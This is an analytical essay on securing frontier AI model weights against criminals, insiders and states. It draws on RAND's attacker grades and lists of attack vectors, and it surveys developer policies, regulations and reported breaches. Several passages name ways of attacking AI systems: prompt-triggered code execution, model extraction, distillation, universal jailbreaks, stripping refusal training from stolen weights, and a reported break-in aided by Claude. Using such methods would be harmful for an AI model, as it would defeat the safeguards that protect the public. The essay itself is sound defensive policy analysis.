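# Protecting AI model weights from criminals, insiders and lesser states when top-tier states can still steal them

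## Model weights, grades of attacker and levels of security

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They are stored in a set of files, and anyone with those files and enough computing hardware can run and modify the model. No leading developer can reliably protect the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at a given time) from top-tier states, which are those able to mount the most capable cyber operations, such as the United States, China or Russia. But most of those who might want the weights, including criminal groups, smaller states and disgruntled employees, have fewer resources, and a developer may be able to stop many of them at a price it can afford. How much this helps when a top-tier state could still steal the weights depends on who can steal what, and on what a thief can do afterwards.

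### What a thief gets

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading closed model, one whose weights stay private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights are the product of that spending, which is why *Securing AI Model Weights* (Sella Nevo and five co-authors, 2024) concentrates on them. That study, from the American research organisation RAND, has given the field much of its vocabulary. Rebuilding a frontier model would require computing power, training data and algorithmic know-how. A thief needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure of calculations that uses the weights, and hardware to run the model on. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word) and thought that a thief might infer the architecture from the weights.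 The price per token is little guide to whether a small group could assemble the machines.

A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and a transfer that large is easier to notice or block than the theft of an algorithmic secret. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, pointed out that such a secret can be a couple of lines of code.

A holder is any actor with its own working copy of a frontier model's weights. A customer instead sends text to the developer's machines and gets text back, so the developer can monitor the traffic, refuse requests, repair flaws for everyone at once and close the account. These controls still apply to criminals who steal a customer's access, but the developer has no account to close when someone steals the weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes a series of cases in which hackers hijacked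 companies' paid access to language models. They ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a single day at some victims, and up to $1 million in total before the victims cut them off.

Distillation, training a model on another model's answers, does not make anyone a holder of the weights either. In September, eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covered the campaigns that American security agencies attributed to six China-based firms. Those campaigns copied abilities but did not take the weights file.

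### Why nobody can recall a copy, and what happens to the safeguards

Most of the evidence on both points comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues write that there is no way to roll back all the copies after release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters casual users, but motivated users can still find a copy that somebody has rehosted or kept on a disk. The developer also cannot force people who run the model themselves to install a fix.

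A stolen file has the same properties, except that it may start with only one holder. The thief can copy it before anyone notices the theft, and returning or deleting one copy doesn't prove that no others exist.

Some safeguards, such as input and output filters, are separate from the model, so a thief can run stolen weights without them. Others are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Someone who holds the weights can undo that training with further training on harmful examples. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working on defences against top-tier states, made the same point about stolen weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that the thief could then redistribute the stripped model at scale.

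Developers can make a model harder to retrain for harm by filtering dangerous material out of its training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this was ten times more effective than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities. OpenAI used some tamper-resistance techniques in the open-weight models it released in August 2025, and reported that versions it had deliberately retrained for harm did not reach its high-capability thresholds. But a company that expects to keep its weights private has less reason to take these precautions than one that plans to release them, and Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen closed weights might have no such protection. They also note that attackers can study open weights to find flaws in similar closed models. If that holds for stolen weights too, a theft would weaken the safeguards on the version that paying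 customers use.

### RAND's five grades

To develop its scale of attackers, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The scale has five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and each grade's budget is for a single operation. Each grade also has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which RAND defines by the attacker it should stop.

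| Attacker | Whom RAND has in mind | People | Time | Budget | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; better hackers firing at random | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Individual professionals; capable groups on untargeted or low-priority jobs | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
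| OC4 | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | 100, including specialists in human spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

An insider is any person, including a contractor or a cloud partner's employee, with legitimate access to a developer's premises or systems.

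An OC4 attacker has ten times the budget of an OC3 attacker, which is one of the smaller increases between levels. The larger difference is state support, which gives the attacker's staff legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. An OC5 attacker also has infrastructure and access that a government has built up over decades.

A system can meet a security level and still be breached by the matching class of attacker. RAND (2024) describes an SL3 system as one that can "likely thwart" OC3 attackers, and an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. RAND also judged that nobody could yet build an SL5 system, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) keeps the same benchmark, describing its main adversary as the equivalent of 1,000 people with up to $1 billion.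 In May 2025, Thiergart informally guessed that most developers were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3.

### Thirty-eight ways to the weights

RAND then listed 38 "attack vectors", or routes by which an attacker might get to the weights, and grouped them into nine categories. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real systems of various kinds.

| Category | Attack vectors |
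|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Flaws that have a patch; reported flaws without a full patch; individual zero-days; zero-days in bulk |
| Compromising credentials | Social engineering; cracking passwords; using exposed credentials; widening access already gained |
| Undermining access control | Weak encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors; flaws in the code; secret material that defeats a protocol |
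| Bypassing the main defences | Misconfiguration; less secure extra copies; less secure alternative logins |
| AI-specific | Flaws in machine-learning software; tampering with its supply chain; prompts that trigger code; model extraction (reconstructing a model by querying it); distillation |
| Hard-to-reach data and networks | Getting into networks with no outside connection; side channels, such as stray electromagnetic signals; wiretaps |
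| Physical access | Reaching sensitive systems directly; planting portable devices; reaching devices kept elsewhere; evading entry controls; defeating hardware protections; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply chain | Services and equipment; outside code and infrastructure; vendors who hold information |
| Human intelligence | Bribery; extortion; planted job candidates; leverage over the organisation; access that the organisation has approved |

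For every vector and every grade of attacker, RAND gives a score from 1 to 5 that stands for a rough chance of success. A 1 means up to 20 percent, a 3 means 40 to 60 percent, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. Take zero-days, software flaws unknown to the maker, for which no fix exists when an attacker exploits them. Finding and using a single one scores 1 for an amateur, 2 for an opportunistic professional, 4 for a crime syndicate and 5 for both grades of state operation. Getting an agent hired at the target company has a different profile. It scores 1 for everybody up to and including OC3, then 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. (Bribing someone who already works there is much easier, and scores 4 at OC3.)

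In RAND's table, three attack vectors score 3 or higher for OC1, five for OC2, 19 for OC3, 29 for OC4 and 36 for OC5. The largest increase is from the lone professional (OC2) to the organised criminal or insider (OC3), rather than from criminals to states. Nine vectors get the lowest score for OC1 to OC3 and a higher score for OC4 or OC5 (RAND's text gives the number as eight). A developer concerned only with the weaker attackers can largely ignore these nine, which include planted job candidates, side channels and armed break-ins.

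RAND's scores assume that the target is an average technology company with SL1 defences, so they describe what attackers can do before anyone has tried hard to stop them. Each score is for the most capable actor within its grade. "Success" means completing a step that helps towards stealing the weights, which may be only one of several needed. Each score also covers only one attempt. If a method works one time in ten, which RAND would score as 1, and ten groups try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

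RAND's experts agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 and much less about OC4 and OC5, so the case for stopping weaker attackers relies on the grades they agreed on most. Some thought the SL3 defences would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### Where the scale is blunt

RAND's grades apply to operations rather than to the countries or groups that run them. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. The same state may therefore target one developer with an OC4 operation and another with an OC5 one. Likewise, a capable criminal group counts as OC2 when it is looking for any easy victim and as OC3 when it has chosen a specific one. SL4 would therefore be useful even against China, because it would stop most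 of China's routine operations, though not the few that are its government's highest priorities.

RAND has no separate grade for mid-tier states such as North Korea or Iran, which have real offensive hacking units but fewer resources and less reach than top-tier states. It places "many foreign intelligence agencies" in OC4, so a developer at SL3 has, on RAND's definitions, a defence against criminals and insiders but none it can count on against a competent foreign service. Partial security means security that stops most attackers but not a determined operation by a top-tier state. Anyone who wants it to keep out mid-tier states as well must either ask for SL4 or show that those states' operations fall short of OC4.

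RAND put a syndicate of ten hackers and a senior researcher with a grudge together in OC3, though they have little in common, because robust defence against either calls for a comparable investment. The budget figures are also misleading, because a state has already paid for its tools and reuses them, so one more operation costs it far less than an outsider would have to spend to do the same. RAND mostly had in mind a foreign government working in secret. A developer whose own government is willing to use state power against it at home would find it significantly harder to protect its weights.

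### The record of thefts

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, although AI companies had suffered other breaches, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email. A brief search of reporting from then to early December 2026 found no confirmed theft from a frontier developer.

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited a Meta language model that had leaked online by March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

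The closest thing to a weight theft by criminals came in October 2026, at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. Intruders used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company later confirmed the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of those accounts. Greig reports that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group out for money. Later that month, intruders reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider. RAND expects both routes, stolen credentials and a weak supplier, to work for a crime syndicate more often than not. Press accounts do not establish whose models were affected or whether anyone copied the weights, and Fireworks is a host,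 not a frontier developer. At least one customer, the software company Notion, used it to serve open-weight models, and a half-finished variant of one of those would have modest value to a thief.

The thin record is more reassuring about some thieves than others. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. A top-tier state could have a frontier model's weights today without the developer knowing. Theft by criminals is probably easier to rule out, because a gang that wants a ransom has to tell the victim what it has, although a gang that can sell the weights privately has no need to reveal the theft.

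## The argument for stopping only the weaker attackers

The case for keeping everyone else out, even if a top-tier state already has the weights, has six premises:

1. Attackers differ widely in skill and resources.
2. Controls that a developer can afford will stop the weaker grades of attacker.
3. Those weaker grades contain many actors, and some of them would be likely to cause a catastrophe if they had the weights.
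4. The risk of a catastrophe rises with the number of holders.
5. A state that steals the weights will usually keep them to itself.
6. Weaker actors cannot easily get the same capability another way.

The conclusion is that partial security lowers the risk of a catastrophe even if a top-tier state succeeds in stealing the weights.

This argument shows only that partial security is worth having. Some people go further and hold that it is enough, at least for now. That claim also assumes that a copy in the hands of a top-tier state adds little risk. Most of the disagreement is over whether partial security is enough.

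### What would sink the conclusion

The conclusion fails if affordable controls don't stop the weaker attackers, if none of those attackers is dangerous, if one more holder of the weights adds no risk, or if the attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere. It still holds, but less strongly, if states pass on what they steal. Most of the premises can also be partly true, and then partial security has some value, but perhaps less than it costs.

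The first two premises require attackers to differ enough that a defence can stop one group without stopping the next. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the lead author of RAND's study said that tens of thousands of OC1 and OC2 attacks are discovered every year, and that capable companies can usually detect and stop them. Fewer cases are known at OC3, and he saw "huge uncertainty" above that level. But he rejected the view that nothing can stop the best state hackers, because countries are known to have wanted certain information and failed to get it. The evidence that defences work is therefore best for hobbyists and lone professionals, while this argument is mostly about organised criminals, terrorists and insiders, who are in OC3.

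The third premise requires that some of the weaker attackers both want to do enormous harm and have the means to run the model. Nevo said that attackers in the lower grades usually want money or attack for fun. A gang that makes its money from ransoms, for example, has no obvious reason to cause a pandemic. The premise therefore depends on a small minority of weaker attackers, and on whoever might buy the weights from the rest.

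The argument also requires that each extra holder of the weights adds to the risk posed by those who already have them. If theft by top-tier states is by far the greater danger, as some people think, shutting out everyone else still lowers the risk, but the developer is spending its money on the smaller part of the problem.

Partial security prevents weaker actors from stealing the weights directly. If a state steals the weights and then sells them, leaks them or loses them to another thief, partial security will only have delayed weaker actors in getting a copy.

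The sixth premise depends on other developers too, because one of the "other ways" is to steal from a different developer. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview from October 2025, Karnofsky, who works on safety policy at Anthropic, said that if ten companies have similar models and one or three of them become impossible to steal from, there is little benefit, because a state will steal from one of the others. He was talking about states, but a criminal gang can also try several developers. Suppose a gang has a 30 percent chance of breaking into any one developer and makes one independent attempt on each of the ten. It has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If three of the ten become impossible to steal from, that chance falls only to 92 percent. A single developer therefore can't count on lowering the overall risk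 much by itself, unless its model is clearly more capable than those of its less careful rivals.

### Denial, delay, cost and deterrence

"Stopping" an attacker can mean several things. Denial means that the attacker never gets the weights. The alternatives are to make the theft slower, to make it more expensive, or to make the attacker afraid to try. Miles Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025) has an example of each:

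- **Denial:** several people must approve any transfer of weights out of the data centre, so a thief who has bribed or hacked one of them gets nothing.
- **Delay:** the developer limits how fast data can leave. If a model takes up two terabytes and the limit is 100 gigabytes a day (the numbers are only for illustration), copying it takes 20 days, and somebody may notice.
- **Cost:** the defences are good enough that stealing the model costs much more than building one like it.
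- **Deterrence:** someone who wants a nuclear weapon is less likely to get killed building one than trying to steal one.

Against a weak attacker, cost and delay can amount to denial. An OC3 group with $1 million to spend can't carry out a theft that costs $5 million, whereas an OC5 operation with a budget of $1 billion could easily afford it. Deterrence tends to work better against governments, because they have territory and trade that others can retaliate against. An anonymous gang may expect never to be found, and some terrorists are willing to die. The argument is therefore for denial against the weaker attackers, even though a developer may manage only delay, cost or deterrence against a top-tier state.

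How much a delay is worth depends on what one is worried about. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo said that in economic competition between countries, a stolen model matters less once newer models overtake it, although the theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He was more worried that somebody would use a model to do something terrible, and a stolen model remains just as dangerous in that respect after its developer builds a better one. Keeping a model from a terrorist group for six months helps only if other people use that time to prepare.

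### "Opportunistic attackers"

The clearest statement of the stronger claim, that partial security is enough for now, comes from an argument on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, accused Anthropic of breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the document in which it sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic had undertaken to protect its weights from corporate espionage teams. But its models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Habryka argued that a senior executive at any of these could order staff to extract the weights. (He put the chance that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 percent.)

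Karnofsky replied that the policy did not cover this threat, and the two disagreed about whether such executives count as insiders. More generally, he was not worried about it because, given how capable models were at the time, his main concern was individuals and small groups of terrorists. He thought "security that screens off most opportunistic attackers" was enough to contain that threat, but added that the answer could change as models became more capable.

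The word "opportunistic" is ambiguous here. RAND uses it for OC2, which covers lone professionals and groups looking for any easy victim. In its May 2025 announcement *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic likewise listed defences against opportunistic theft under ASL-2, the lower of its two security standards, and required more for ASL-3. Taken literally, Karnofsky's test wouldn't require stopping a competent gang that had targeted Anthropic specifically. He presumably didn't mean that, since the ASL-3 standard he was defending covered organised cybercrime groups and terrorist organisations. Anyone who borrows the phrase should say which meaning they intend, because the two are about one security level apart.

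Karnofsky's claim also needs the extra premise about states. Anthropic's policy at the time, which Habryka quotes, left out state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, on the grounds that testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This premise is plausible for a model whose main danger is that it could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon, since a major state has its own weapons scientists. It is much less plausible for a model that can do the work of a top research team.

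The recommendations for the whole industry in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) imply that partial security is enough only up to a certain level of capability. Where the danger is that a model helps people with basic technical training make known weapons, the policy recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. Once models can automate research in fields such as weapons development or AI itself, it recommends that developers be able to show that stealing the weights would not make even a team backed by a top-tier state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

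### The case for stopping states as well

Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks developers can and should protect some weights even from sophisticated states. He accepts much of the pessimists' case: an attacker needs only one way in, a top state may be willing to spend a billion dollars, and no developer with a lead of a few months can accept security that halves the speed of its research.

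Brundage is optimistic because weights are unusually well suited to being guarded. He expects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, but weights are much larger and few people need direct access to them. Even the developer's own researchers mostly just need to send the model text and get answers back. A data centre could let approved kinds of queries and responses through, up to a daily volume limit, and hold anything else for review. Guards would watch everyone who came near the chips, and well-funded teams of testers would keep trying to break in. Brundage would do this only for the most sensitive models. He also wants governments and companies to share the cost of the research, so that paying for it doesn't make any developer fall behind its rivals.

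Brundage points to the private keys at the root of the internet's encryption. Stealing one could be worth billions of dollars, yet their owners routinely keep them safe even though billions of people rely on them. Keys seem easier to protect than weights, though, because a root key is tiny and can stay offline, whereas a commercial model has to be loaded onto many working machines. Habryka infers from the regions where customers can use Claude, Anthropic's model, that its weights are in a great many ordinary commercial data centres. Brundage also noted that confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a machine works on it, could not yet handle full-sized models, and that nobody had tested it enough against serious attackers. His argument makes weight security against states look possible, but it doesn't show that a company could have it soon while selling the model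 to millions of customers.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo writes that if American national security came to depend tomorrow on keeping AI systems safe from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to do it. So if partial security is enough only until models reach some level of capability, a developer that waits until then to start on SL5 will be too late. Nevo doesn't expect the market to solve this, because a backdoor that a foreign power plants for use in wartime doesn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime, and a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't loses ground to them.

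He therefore proposes a government programme lasting two to three years. It would fund work on tamper-resistant hardware, on software that developers can mathematically verify, and on the screening of staff. American intelligence agencies would attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days and physical break-ins, to find the weaknesses first. The government would build a small, highly secure data centre that could run models but not train them, and which could take in a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Nevo calls the aim "optionality": the country would have the tools for SL5 without having to use them on every model, so building them need not slow AI development down. (Using them might.)

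This is consistent with the modest conclusion. Nevo's programme is also meant to stop the "overwhelming majority" of attackers, with SL5 available as an additional level. It covers sabotage and tampering as well as theft, and an argument about the number of holders doesn't apply to a state that breaks in to alter a model rather than copy it.

The strongest reply to both men is that strong enough security may not be achievable in time. In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching, within two years, capabilities that would call for protection from state-backed attackers under the company's old policy. He saw no plausible way to get that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the use of models so severely that the effect would be similar. He thought Anthropic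 would be mistaken to do either alone, since at least some of its competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity. Karnofsky was defending a policy change he had led, at a company that the old policy would have burdened. Still, he had previously promoted commitments like those in the old policy, and his view is consistent with RAND's judgement of SL5.

His objection to acting alone doesn't apply to Nevo's proposal, which is for a national programme because no company can bear the cost alone. The objection about time still applies, because a programme of two to three years could easily finish after the models it was meant to protect had arrived.

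Karnofsky also doubts that weight security is the best use of a security team's effort. He worries that Anthropic's focus on it led the company to neglect duller improvements that would help against many kinds of attack. In the 80,000 Hours interview he suggested putting more weight on preventing sabotage, where each company's efforts count separately. If attackers have tampered with seven models out of ten, having three that still work as intended is very useful. Anthropic still plans "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, but it will not commit to meeting its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

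## Which attackers companies and regulators plan to stop

Partial security is already the policy of the leading AI companies. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Every developer it covered promises to protect its weights against more sophisticated thieves as its models become more dangerous, which implies that today's security will stop only some attackers. But some companies plan to stop only weaker attackers than the argument for partial security assumes.

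### Anthropic's thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in July 2026. It lists what the company recommends for the whole industry alongside what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do.

| What the model can do | Security recommended for every frontier developer | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft, so that individuals and fairly small teams gain little from stealing weights | Keep its current ASL-3 protections, or improve on them |
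| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Roughly SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of misuse |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, for example in weapons or in AI itself | Roughly SL4, with a strong argument that theft would not help even a team backed by a top-tier state | "Moonshot" research on security, and full logging of its own AI development |

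The middle row covers models that would let a team with, say, a few million dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programmes do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for such models but promises only ASL-3, so the company could follow its own plan fully and still be a full security level below what it recommends.

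The problem with the last row is that SL4 is not designed to stop a top-tier state's highest-priority operations, so it is hard to see how a developer at SL4 could argue that such a state would gain nothing by stealing its weights.

Anthropic says security should match the strongest plausible attacker outside any credible safety regime for the industry. Members of the regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. If the United States and China both joined and could verify each other's compliance, an American developer could leave China's best hackers out of its planning. SL4 might then be enough if the strongest remaining attacker was a state like North Korea. If China stayed out, the same rule would call for SL5. No such regime binds the two countries today, so on a strict reading the rule requires SL5, which RAND thought nobody could yet build.

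I think the rule is sensible in principle, because what matters is how a holder would behave and not only how well it hacks.

But a state can join a regime and keep stealing, and the most capable hackers are the hardest to catch, which makes the word "credible" important.

Anthropic does promise to delay development in two situations, both involving models past the last threshold in the table. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, but Anthropic cannot yet do so itself. Neither promise applies when rivals are close behind and careless, the situation that led the company to rewrite its policy.

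### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

ASL-3 is the standard that Anthropic applies to its most capable models. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the company said that the standard should protect weights against most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals, hacktivists, corporate spies and "unsophisticated insiders". It put three groups out of scope:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance with new kinds of attack or through a compromised insider;
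- about ten non-state groups that have the resources or backing of a state and can develop new attacks using zero-days;
- sophisticated insiders, and insiders with persistent access to systems that process the weights.

Anthropic excludes operations aimed at it by any state, so a North Korean one is out of scope just as a Chinese one is. State hackers who attack companies indiscriminately and happen to hit Anthropic are still in scope. Anthropic does not name the ten or so non-state groups, so outsiders cannot easily check the number.

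Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or who can request access for a limited time. Because this definition depends on access and not skill, the exclusion covers even an ordinary engineer who can request access for an afternoon. RAND puts insiders in OC3, along with crime syndicates, so ASL-3 requires less protection against insiders than SL3 does, despite the similar name.

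People who argue for partial security usually say it will protect model weights from criminals, lesser states and opportunistic insiders. Anthropic's standard clearly covers criminals, but it covers only some insiders and excludes any lesser state that chooses Anthropic as a target.

In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic excluded more insiders from the attackers it plans to stop. Until then, the only insiders it had excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic explained that it was guarding against a weapons scenario in which large numbers of people get a model without safeguards. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that reliably defeats its safeguards, than through theft. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so the company thought they made no significant difference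 to the risk.

This reasoning works if the insider keeps the weights or sells them to a single buyer, but not if he posts them online. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak, but once the weights are public, anyone with the hardware to run them permanently has an unguarded model.

The company has since disclosed that about 50,000 people working for outside firms used its models without the filters that block dangerous biology, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog ai.rud.is' reading of the company's second such report. The filters were missing from May 2025 to April 2026, across some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse, although the same fault had stopped the filters from recording what they would have flagged. The episode supports the company's view that theft is only one way for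 many people to get an unguarded model, but it offers little evidence of what a determined group would do with the weights themselves.

### What changed in August 2026

Anthropic's main change in its August report was to raise its rating of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". On weight security, it kept the same scope and listed the same ten controls. In February it had said that stopping sophisticated insiders and the best state hackers would take more investment than it had yet made. In August it added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could meet that standard.

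ai.rud.is also summarises Anthropic's reasons for expecting the job to get harder. The company keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose own security varies. Models are improving faster than defences, which raises the skill of the attackers who want them. And as developers verify customers more strictly and make distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. If that is right, then a developer that closes the easier routes to a model's abilities has to spend more on guarding the weights just to stay where it was.

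Outsiders can also see less of how well the controls work. In February, Anthropic marked a redaction on only one control, but in August it redacted its caveats on six of the ten, without saying which. There are good reasons not to tell thieves where the gaps are, but readers can't judge how often each control fails from a list of them.

The report also revealed a model, "Model 2", that customers cannot use. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation, and that the company intends to keep Model 2 for internal use. Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but a thief who took the weights would get a model that nobody could buy.

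A company can leave states out of its formal standard and still try to defend against them. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had hired from the CIA as foreign spies targeted AI companies. Such hires may well make theft harder for a state, even though OpenAI cannot promise to prevent it.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

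Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, uses RAND's security levels. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give people of low or medium means serious help with a mass-casualty weapon. It recommends SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate it.

SL2 is a surprisingly low security level for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, since RAND designed it to stop a lone professional, not a crime syndicate. Google DeepMind reasoned that the people such a model would help most probably couldn't steal it. That is true of many would-be terrorists, but the reasoning holds only if the thief is also the user. A syndicate with no interest in biological weapons could steal the weights and sell them to someone who wants to build one.

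OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets security requirements by a model's capability and does not grade attackers. Models with "High" capability need security controls that meet a matching "High" standard, for which OpenAI lists good practices such as threat modelling, minimal access rights and independent audits. At "Critical" capability, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security. This approach gives the company room to adapt, but outsiders can't tell from the framework whether a given control is meant to stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

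### What the law asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its safety and security chapter requires each signatory to set a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outside attackers not backed by a state, insiders, and any others the developer should expect given what its models can do. The Code does not name top-tier states, so whether a developer must plan for them depends on what counts as "expected".

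The Code requires the security goal to cover insiders, which is in tension with Anthropic's exclusions. It is up to the European Commission's AI Office to decide whether covering only insiders who have no authorised access to the weights is enough. The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. This exemption applies the argument's sixth premise, that there is little point in guarding a model's weights when thieves can get a better model for free.

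California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by "internal or external parties". This covers every attacker from junior employees to foreign states, but the law doesn't require the defences to stop attackers of any particular skill level. Each developer decides how ambitious its framework is, but can be fined for breaking it.

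The two regimes also treat thefts differently. The EU Code requires signatories to report a serious breach, such as the loss of weights, within five days. SB 53 counts a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. That part of the definition would not cover a theft by a state that only studied the weights, or by a gang that was still looking for a buyer.

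### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including China's (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters carried the story but could not independently verify it.

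Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, since an outsider can't see most of the controls that matter, but a reviewer without access can also miss weaknesses, so the true level could be lower or higher than the rating. Anthropic doesn't say in any of the published accounts that it fully meets SL3. The rating also fits Thiergart's informal guess of May 2025.

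A review with full access would do more to settle the matter. Anthropic says that outside reviewers of its Risk Reports will see nearly everything, but it requires an outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the automated-research threshold. The trust that oversees the company can also request one, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August report.

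The argument for partial security already assumes that the two companies can't stop China. The doubt about SL3 is a bigger problem for that argument, because SL3 is the level meant to stop organised criminals. By RAND's scores, a crime syndicate has 14 more workable attack vectors than a lone professional. A developer that has SL2 and part of SL3 may have closed many of these, but a syndicate could still steal the weights through any one left open.

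A small shortfall could matter a good deal if several groups try. Suppose that three syndicates each make one serious, independent attempt in a year. If each has a 10 percent chance against a complete SL3 defence, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27 percent. If gaps in the defence raise each group's chance to 30 percent, the figure is 66 percent. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones.)

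There is some evidence that small teams can get into AI companies' systems. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that the break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme. An attacker who gets into a company's systems still has much to do before copying terabytes of weights out of them.

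The argument is about what partial security would achieve if developers had it, so an unfinished SL3 does not refute it. But an unfinished SL3 does undermine the argument as a defense of current security, because a company can't say it has accepted the risk from top-tier states in order to shut out everyone else if it hasn't yet done so.

It also leaves the second premise, that affordable controls stop the weaker attackers, less certain. Perhaps the controls are affordable but the companies have not made them a priority. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, takes a similar view, saying that the companies "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to". Or the controls may be more burdensome than they appear. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen wants companies to isolate their systems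 from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can reach, all of which could slow the development of models. But Rosen was talking about defence against states, and a company could stop most criminals without going so far.

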